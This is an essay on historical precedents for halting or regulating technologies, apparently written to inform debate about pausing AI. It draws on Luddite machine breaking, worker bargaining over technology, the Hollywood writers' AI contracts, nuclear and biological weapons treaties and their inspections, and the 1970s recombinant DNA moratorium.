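Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called this kind of wrecking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in small groups scattered over many villages, so they could not easily organise a strike or stop strikebreakers from replacing them. Most rented their frames from the firms they were bargaining with. Breaking a frame hurt the owner's business and prevented strikebreakers from using it. English weavers and miners had used the method for more than a century, often against machines that nobody disliked. Miners in the north-east won a sizeable pay rise after burning pit machinery in the 1740s.

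Other methods were closed to the Luddites or had failed. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 imposed severe penalties on workers who formed unions, as the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* explains. Textile workers petitioned Parliament to enforce the old laws protecting their trades, but Parliament repealed some of those laws instead. One petition supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures but achieved almost nothing. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence drew about as many signatures from a far larger population.

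Historians disagree about how broad a cause the Luddites represented. The best-known account, E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), sought to rescue them and other losers of the Industrial Revolution from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Thompson allowed that their hostility to industry may have been backward-looking, but saw their revolt as a turning point at which working people resisted a government that had stopped protecting them and left wages to the market. Richard Jones, then a research student, disputed this on the movement's bicentenary. He found that the Luddites were elite craftsmen with local grievances, and that no more than a couple of thousand ever took part, in an industry employing a million (University of Cambridge, 2012). Most attacks involved between four and ten men.

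Jones's numbers count against a mass uprising, but they are weaker evidence of how many people sympathised. Hobsbawm found that nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on a single Luddite, though plenty of small employers must have known who had broken their frames. Griffin qualifies Hobsbawm's view that rioting took the place of unions where they hardly existed yet, pointing out that the Wiltshire shearmen who rioted in 1802 already had something like a union, while many Nottinghamshire villages had none.

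### What machine breaking won

Luddites in the Midlands carried out at least a hundred attacks and destroyed about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames, according to Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*. The destroyed frames were worth £6,000 to £10,000, and the first wave of attacks across all three Luddite regions did perhaps £100,000 of damage. The government sent 12,000 troops, far more than Wellington had taken to Portugal and Spain in 1808. In March 1812 Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death. The maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Parliament repealed the act at the end of 1813.

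In April 1812 about 150 men attacked Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire. Soldiers inside fired on them, and two attackers died. Later that month Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, and the authorities hanged George Mellor and others in January 1813. Binfield dates the decline of Yorkshire Luddism from the failed attack and the murder, which suggests that violence against AI companies could also set back the campaign for a halt.

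The Luddites won small gains. After the first attacks, merchants in Nottingham agreed to restore earlier rates of pay, though not all kept their word. Binfield lists "some wage and usage concessions" among the reasons the movement ended, together with cheaper food, the return of foreign trade, and the government's soldiers and spies. In 1812 the knitters also asked Parliament for a law on the quality of their goods and the way merchants paid them. The House of Commons passed a weakened version, but the House of Lords rejected it. Two years later Parliament repealed the old apprenticeship laws.

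Elsewhere, machine breaking delayed the use of machines for years. After the Wiltshire riots of 1802, most cloth manufacturers there waited several years before adopting shearing frames. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines. Hobsbawm judged this the most effective machine breaking of all, because the machines never returned on the old scale. *Rage against the Machines* used differences in soil to show that threshing machines helped cause the riots, and a working paper of the same title reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas. The riots may not explain all of the slowdown, since these areas were often poor already.

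The clearest contrast is with France, where crowds destroyed hundreds of spinning machines in 1789. The French state was collapsing and could not promise to protect factory owners, so many put off mechanising for a decade or more. War and revolution would have discouraged investment anyway, but the comparison fits the English evidence. Machine breakers could delay a technology as long as its owners doubted that the government would defend them, and in England the 12,000 troops removed that doubt.

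Delaying machines in one place could also hurt the local industry. Hobsbawm mentions that fear of the weavers was supposed to have kept new machines out of Norwich. Griffin writes that by 1816, competition from mechanized Yorkshire had put the once huge cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia almost completely out of work. Yorkshire had other advantages, including more capital, so the weavers' resistance doesn't fully explain the decline. But opponents of pausing AI in one country expect something similar to happen there.

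### The Lucas Plan

Lucas Aerospace made aircraft components, and about half its work was military. By the mid-1970s it had cut thousands of jobs and planned to cut more. Its shop stewards, the representatives elected by union members at each workplace, had formed an unofficial committee called the Combine, which brought together many unions from sites across the country. In 1974 they went to see Tony Benn, the minister for industry, who encouraged them to draw up their own plan for the company.

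The stewards first asked about 180 outside experts and institutions what a workforce like theirs could usefully make. Only a handful replied, so the stewards sent a questionnaire to their own members, asking what skills and machine tools each site had and what the workers, who were also consumers, thought the company should make. They used the answers to develop about 150 product ideas, which filled six volumes. The Combine published its plan in January 1976.

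One proposal was a bus that could run on both roads and railways. Its rubber tyres gripped the rails much better than steel wheels, so it could climb far steeper slopes than a train. A poor country could therefore build a line for it without paying for as many tunnels and cuttings. Another proposal was the Hobcart, a small vehicle that let children with spina bifida move around on their own. The plan also included heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid engines for cars.

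Management refused to negotiate. It said the company would stay in aerospace, and it would discuss job losses only with the officially recognised unions, not with the Combine. The commercial objection had some force, since Lucas had no experience of selling buses or equipment for disabled children, and a clever prototype may not become a profitable product. But Mike Cooley, a designer at Lucas and one of the leading stewards, later wrote that an Australian spina bifida association had wanted 2,000 Hobcarts, and that the company turned the order down because they did not fit its product range. Managers also had a reason to refuse regardless of the designs, because accepting the plan would have given the workforce a say in what the company made.

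The stewards had little power to make the company adopt the plan. Benn had moved to another ministry before it was finished, and the government told the stewards to take it up with the company. National union officials were wary of a committee that bypassed them. The workers could have gone on strike, but that would have put little pressure on a company that wanted fewer workers.

The campaign may have saved or postponed some jobs. Its supporters nominated the plan for the Nobel Peace Prize in 1979, and Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1981. He went to work for the Greater London Council, which set up workshops where local people could develop products with help from engineers, until the national government abolished the council in 1986. A prototype of the road-rail bus ran. Heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid cars eventually became large industries, though other companies built them and there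 is little reason to think the plan was the cause. Their success suggests that the stewards were good judges of technology, which makes the plan a useful test, because the company ignored the designs even though they were promising.

### Unions and computers in Scandinavia

Norwegian unions started with more power. From 1971 to 1973 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard on the systems employers were introducing to plan and control production. Local union groups studied the systems at their own workplaces and decided what they wanted changed. The project produced textbooks and courses instead of software, so workers could argue with managers and their technical experts on more equal terms.

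It also led to "data agreements", under which employers had to tell workers about planned computer systems early and in language they could understand. Unions could elect representatives who specialised in these questions. In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a general agreement of this kind, which extended such agreements well beyond the metal industry.

Union negotiators then found that suppliers had usually finished designing a system before they saw it, so the negotiators could only ask for small changes or try to reject it. This was the Collingridge dilemma in a single workplace. The UTOPIA project (1981–1985) tried to involve unions earlier in the design. The Nordic graphic workers' unions worked with Swedish and Danish researchers, including Pelle Ehn and Susanne Bødker, to design computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. They wanted the tools to use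 typographers' skills, while most of the industry was trying to make those skills unnecessary.

Typographers could not tell from a technical specification whether a tool would suit them, so the researchers built mock-ups from plywood, paper and slides, with a cardboard box as the laser printer. The typographers acted out their work with these and said what was wrong. The results contributed to a commercial system for handling text and images. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested part of it, but the system never sold widely, and cheap desktop publishing on personal computers soon overtook it.

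UTOPIA's methods spread much further than its product. Designers around the world now use mock-ups and workshops with future users, a practice usually called participatory design or co-design. Most of these users have no union agreement behind them, and the company that invited them decides which of their suggestions to follow. They can make a product better to use, but they would find it hard to stop one that the company wants to sell.

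### The Hollywood writers' contracts

In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Carpenter reported in *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers’ new WGA contract* that the deal that ended the strike regulated the studios' use of it. AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and must tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. This approach, which accepts the machine and regulates who uses it and on what terms, resembles that of the Nottinghamshire knitters.

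The contract left open whether studios could use scripts to train AI models, and the Writers Guild of America (WGA) returned to the question in 2026. This time it reached a deal within weeks, without a strike (Fortune, 2026). Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026), and it runs until May 2030. It keeps all the 2023 protections, according to the union's summary. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must now notify the union, which can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers.

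That is a modest gain, because a studio can listen to the union's request for payment and say no. The union had used much of its bargaining power on its troubled health fund, securing $280 million in new money from the companies while agreeing that members would pay more for their own care. The World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) called the writers' and actors' contracts a coordinated betrayal by union leaders. That website is hostile to union leaderships in general, and more than 90 per cent of those voting in each union voted for its contract. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, describes its contract in *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) as building on the gains of 2023. The critics are right, though, that the writers did not win much on AI training.

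Still, the 2023 rules survived a full round of negotiation, whereas no Luddite agreement on pay lasted long. The studios knew the writers could stop production, as they had three years earlier. The writers have that power only as long as the studios need them. If by 2030 AI can produce scripts that audiences will accept, the union will have much less bargaining power in its next negotiation, whatever the terms of its current contract.

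### Design and bargaining power

This history gives some support to the advice to engage with design. The Norwegian metalworkers got lasting rights to information by studying the technology, and they could not have made sensible demands otherwise. Smashing frames showed the merchants that knitters were angry, but a national rule on wide frames or apprentices required someone to draft a law and Parliament to pass it.

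The advice fails if it treats protest as a substitute that people should give up. Riots and a petition worked together in a dispute among weavers in the west of England in 1726 and 1727. When employers cut their pay, the weavers broke into workshops and destroyed cloth and tools. The government thought the employers had provoked them and urged both sides to help prepare a proper petition to Parliament. Parliament then approved an agreement that, in Hobsbawm's account, gave the weavers very much what they wanted in return for a perfunctory apology for the riots. The riots got the government's attention and the petition gave it a proposal to enact, but the weavers also needed a government willing to listen, which the Luddites lacked some eighty years later.

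The Lucas stewards had the best-developed proposals of any of these cases and won the least. This is only one company, and the stewards were asking for more than the writers or the Norwegians, since they wanted to change what the firm produced. But their experience is a warning for people who draft treaties or safer designs for AI and expect a good proposal to be enough, because companies that expect to profit from the existing design can decline to discuss alternatives, as Lucas did.

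Timing affects bargaining power too. Hobsbawm observed that employers tended to introduce machines when trade was good and jobs were plentiful, so few workers objected. By the time a slump came, other people were already working the machines, and the old craftsmen could break things but no longer set terms. The writers, by contrast, acted while the studios still depended on them. People who want a halt to AI have fewer ways to apply pressure, since most of them neither work for the AI companies nor own anything the companies need. They mainly have their votes. The companies' employees could also withhold their labour, if enough of them were persuaded.

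## Nuclear and biological weapons: one treaty with inspections, one without

The workers in those disputes could only bargain with their employers, whereas governments can pass laws that bind a whole industry. Since 1945 governments have also negotiated with one another over weapons that could kill millions. PauseAI's feasibility page lists the treaty on biological weapons among its reasons for hope, while sceptics point to the nuclear arms race. The two histories differ mainly in what outsiders could check. Inspectors count nuclear material in most of the world's countries, but nobody carries out inspections under the convention on biological weapons. One of the governments that drafted that convention went on to build the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

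### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government seriously considered giving them up. A committee under the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own every uranium and thorium mine in the world, license civil nuclear power and look for secret weapons work (Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026). It would also do its own research, because inspectors who fell behind the science would not recognise a threat. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would hold them all if the scheme broke down (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

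President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, but Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed it. He added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that the United States wanted them to reveal both before it decided whether to continue.

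Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The Americans refused to disarm first and trust the Soviet Union not to build a bomb in secret.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946. A newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* gives the vote as ten to nothing, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The chance for international control, if there ever was one, had probably passed long before the first Soviet test in 1949. The Department of Energy's *International Control*, an official American history, calls the plan a dead letter by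 early 1947. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 forum post that applies the story to AI, instead describes haggling that lasted until the 1949 test ended the chance for international control.

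Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. One obstacle was that the Americans would have needed so much access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb programme that Stalin would have seen the inspections themselves as a mortal threat. Many American officials also felt no urgency, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought that the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the uranium. The two countries together had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

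### The 1963 test ban

The superpowers' first important nuclear agreement was much narrower. By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout from bomb tests was appearing in American wheat and milk, and voters in several countries wanted the tests to stop. The talks stalled over underground tests, which seemed impossible to verify without visiting the site. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would discover how few usable weapons they had.

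While the diplomats argued, both governments stopped testing in November 1958. The moratorium lasted nearly three years without inspections. By 1961 President Kennedy's advisers suspected the Soviet Union of testing secretly underground, and a Gallup poll found that Americans favoured testing by two to one. National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure to resume on both sides. In August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would start again, and carried out 31 tests in three months, which it could hardly have done without preparing during the pause. The length of the moratorium offers some hope to people who want AI companies to pause voluntarily, but the way it ended is a reason for worry.

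After the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators dropped underground tests from the proposed ban and finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in twelve days. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. France and China did not sign, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes.

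The treaty greatly reduced fallout but barely slowed weapons development. Underground testing increased afterwards, according to an EBSCO encyclopaedia entry. In 1996 the United Nations adopted a treaty banning all tests, but the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, and it has never come into force.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they gained access to civil nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

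The two superpowers wanted this treaty more than they had ever wanted Baruch's plan. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation: by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained if nobody else acquired the same power. Stalin had seen Baruch's plan as a way to preserve an American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues therefore doubt that an AI agreement is likely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would be.

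The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It is much weaker than the authority Acheson and Lilienthal had in mind, since it inspects nuclear material without owning it. Their committee doubted that inspection could work at all, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant. But the ownership they preferred would have failed because, as Summerscales explains, uranium ore turned out to be more common than anyone had thought, so no authority could have controlled all of it.

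Ore alone does not make a bomb, however. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or uranium that someone has enriched until about 90 per cent of it is the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Both routes require large, expensive plants, and both materials give off radiation that instruments can recognise. The agency follows them in several steps, which it calls safeguards:

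1. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility.
2. Each facility's operators divide it into accounting zones and record everything that enters or leaves a zone.
3. About once a year the operators measure everything in the zone and compare the total with their records.
4. Inspectors check the figures. They count items, identify the contents with radiation detectors and send samples to the agency's laboratory near Vienna.
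5. Between visits, cameras record what happens in storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.
6. To look for undeclared work, inspectors wipe surfaces for microscopic particles and study satellite photographs. In countries that have accepted an additional agreement, dating from 1997, they can also ask to visit other sites at short notice.
7. If the agency cannot account for something, its governing board can report the country to the Security Council.

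The third step depends on a simple sum. Let *B* be the stock at the beginning of the period, *R* the material received, *S* the material shipped out and *E* the stock at the end. The material unaccounted for is then

*U* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*.

If nobody has stolen or hidden anything, *U* should be zero, apart from measurement error. That error hardly matters at a reactor, where inspectors count whole fuel assemblies, but it matters a great deal at a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium. Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error of the balance is 1 per cent, or 80 kg. If inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss and accept false alarms 5 per cent of the time, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or roughly 260 kg. The agency assumes that 8 kg is enough for a bomb, so someone could divert enough for more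 than thirty bombs before the yearly balance reliably showed it. Inspectors therefore also need cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

Safeguards failed in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared but missed its secret weapons programme. The 1997 agreement was a response to this failure.

In North Korea, the inspectors did find a problem. Their samples suggested in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to the sites that could have settled the question, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iran, the agency estimated by mid-2025 that the country had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a level no ordinary power reactor needs. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation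 with the agency. Inspectors can warn governments that a country may be breaking its promise, but governments still have to decide how to respond.

### Nine nuclear states

At President Kennedy's news conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a test ban after years of failure. Kennedy warned that without one there might be ten nuclear states by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to the news-summary website Real Time 1960s. There are now nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

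The treaty was not the only reason for this. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger of failing to get one. Several of the countries most able to build a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection instead, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. But inspections did help, because a country that gives up the bomb wants to know that its neighbours have done the same. Argentina and Brazil, which had rival nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other.

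A few countries have given up weapons they already had. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave Russia the nuclear weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine received assurances about its borders in return, and Russia has since invaded it. Libya surrendered its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels with NATO air support overthrew its leader. A government considering disarmament today will take what happened to Ukraine and Libya into account.

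The countries that kept nuclear weapons now have far fewer than at the peak. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and now has about 12,000, including retired ones awaiting dismantling. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War. The first US–Soviet arms treaties, known as SALT, had only slowed the growth of the arsenals. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites SALT as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. It concedes that SALT did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals, but says that it prepared the way for treaties that did. That seems fair, although the process took nearly two decades.

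### After New START

The last of those treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases up to eighteen times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would still respect the limits.

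The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") reports that Moscow offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up in August, Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue at all. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

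The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, declared that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the same countries, with Britain and France, have had such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, and that no negotiations are under way. The association campaigns for disarmament and wants more than most governments do, but the facts support its complaint.

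The expiry leaves both countries without the inspections and data exchanges they would have used to check whether the other was adding warheads, though it doesn't prove that either is doing so. An AI treaty with an end date would carry the same risk, and its members would have to negotiate a replacement while the technology was still changing.

### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The country had been developing them since the Second World War, and its tests suggested they could kill on a very large scale.

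Nixon's advisers nevertheless thought the weapons had little military use. Germs act slowly, drift with the wind and may infect the attacker's own side, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Germ weapons were also cheap, so by perfecting them the Americans would show much poorer countries how to threaten a superpower. Nixon had political reasons to give them up too. Protesters were condemning the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army site in Utah after a nerve-gas test. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued inside the government for giving up germ weapons altogether.

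The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and now has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they may keep germs for peaceful or protective purposes in quantities that those purposes justify. The convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and American officials doubted they could work anyway. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it lost little by signing a treaty it could not verify.

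### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme when it signed, and soon greatly expanded it. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medicines but also developed weapons. Later estimates put the whole programme, including the military laboratories, at up to 60,000 people and dozens of sites. Its scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war and worked on strains that would resist antibiotics.

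On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that many Western scientists, including Meselson, found plausible at the time. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the plant that day. Livestock had died further along the same line.

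The West learned how big the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British officials visited several sites in 1991, their hosts still denied that the programme existed. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had existed and that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and foreigners never got into the main military laboratories.

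Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact ended its program, but could not prove it without inspections. The lack of inspections therefore let the Soviet Union cheat and gave its scientists no reason to believe that anyone else was complying.

The convention still had some effect. No government today says it has biological weapons, whereas several openly declare their nuclear ones. A government that has to hide a weapon cannot publicly threaten anyone with it, and has to worry that defectors will reveal it. But the Soviet case shows that tens of thousands of people can work on a banned technology for almost two decades before the outside world learns how large the effort is.

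### Talks on verification in 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch violators and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence research.

American policy seemed to change in September 2025, when President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had opposed verification for more than two decades, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advises other countries to worry less about the details and use the opportunity.

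More than fifty years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, its members are still discussing whether and how to check on one another. A working group has been considering verification and six other subjects in a four-year process. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that only five days of negotiation remained after the August session. The delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but were still arguing over when a country may refuse to export biological materials and equipment. Even if they finish in time, they can only make recommendations to a conference in 2027.

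### Why plutonium is easier to inspect than anthrax

A nuclear weapons programme needs kilograms of a material that only a few kinds of plant can produce, while a germ-weapons programme can start from a single vial because germs multiply. The tanks that grow them may be the same kind that a company uses to make vaccines, and the staff can sterilise them before an inspector arrives. Anthrax also occurs naturally in soil and cattle, which is why the story about the meat lasted for thirteen years. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials, unevenly distributed around the world. People who draft AI treaties hope that advanced chips can serve as a similar bottleneck.

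Chemical weapons complicate this contrast. Factories around the world handle chemicals that could help make nerve gas, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for inspections. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared, though Syria had kept some of its weapons back and used them. Inspections can therefore be useful even when a weapon doesn't require a very scarce input, especially when a government is destroying weapons it admits to having. Hidden programmes are much harder to find, and inspectors have the best chance of finding one when the weapon requires a scarce, detectable input.

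### Commercial and strategic value

Many people think these cases say little about AI, because nobody was making money from anthrax bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe include this in their list of differences between AI and nuclear technology. Private companies lead AI development and already sell AI around the world, while in the 1940s governments controlled nuclear technology and nobody knew what it would be worth commercially.

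But the nuclear treaty covers a commercial industry. Countries accepted inspectors partly because the treaty offered them help with civil nuclear power in return. This worked because inspectors can tell the permitted activity from the forbidden one. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent or less, far below what a bomb needs. The commercial objection is stronger for AI if the product companies most want to sell is the powerful system a treaty would forbid.

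Governments limited nuclear weapons despite their enormous strategic value, as advocates of a halt can also reply, but they did so where the powerful countries had to give up the least. The superpowers agreed to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and they capped their own arsenals when each already had enough to destroy the other. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons gain little further value once a country can strike back after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. The countries that went without nuclear weapons often had American protection as an alternative, and the United States had nuclear weapons when Nixon gave up biological ones. This fits the claim by Barnett and his co-authors that societies can give up a technology when they have a good substitute.

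A prohibition on superintelligence would be harder to achieve than nuclear arms control, because the leading countries would have to stop while they still expected to gain from continuing. The superpowers already had thousands of warheads when the Cuban missile crisis persuaded them that nuclear war endangered them both.

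## Biologists who stopped their own work: recombinant DNA, gene-edited babies and mirror life

Governments negotiated the weapons treaties, and the scientists who built the weapons had little say. In biology, researchers have several times agreed to stop their own experiments without a treaty or inspectors. The Future of Life Institute relied on this history in its 2023 letter, which listed human cloning and heritable gene editing in a footnote among the things society had already paused. The oldest moratorium, on recombinant DNA, gave way to rules that allowed nearly all the work. The norm against gene-edited babies has lasted longer, although one scientist broke it and companies now want to change it. The newest effort concerns mirror life, which nobody yet knows how to make.

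### The Berg letter

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they found enzymes that cut DNA and leave "sticky" ends, so they could splice a toad's or a virus's DNA into a bacterium, which would copy the added DNA every time it divided. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan from one of Berg's students, phoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed that part of the work. In 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen could easily join DNA from different sources. The audience voted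 to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy gave the job to Berg.

His committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* that July. The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The members admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. Boyer and Cohen both signed, though few people had more to gain from continuing the research.

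The committee left much of the field alone and asked for an international meeting early the following year to decide what to do next. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". Roy Curtiss, a geneticist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already started.

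Nobody inspected the laboratories, so secret violations are possible, but a biologist would have gained little from one. Scientists earn credit by publishing their results, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation.

### Asilomar and the levels of containment

About 150 people, around ninety of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They argued for most of four days. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed Berg's letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might sue the scientists after an accident and which government agencies might step in to regulate them. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to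 reach their own agreement.

On the last morning, the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner called for a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and nearly everyone agreed. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the organisers' statement as a whole.

The statement's main principle was that the precautions should match the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

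| Level of risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
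| High | Work that could create a severe danger to people or the environment | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |

Even in the safest laboratories, scientists were still not to copy DNA from highly dangerous germs, copy genes for toxins, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The halt lasted longer for some experiments than for others. The vote came seven months after the letter, and the next day the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. Irving Johnson, who worked on insulin at the drug company Eli Lilly, put the length of the halt at two years, because NIH did not issue its full guidelines until June 1976.

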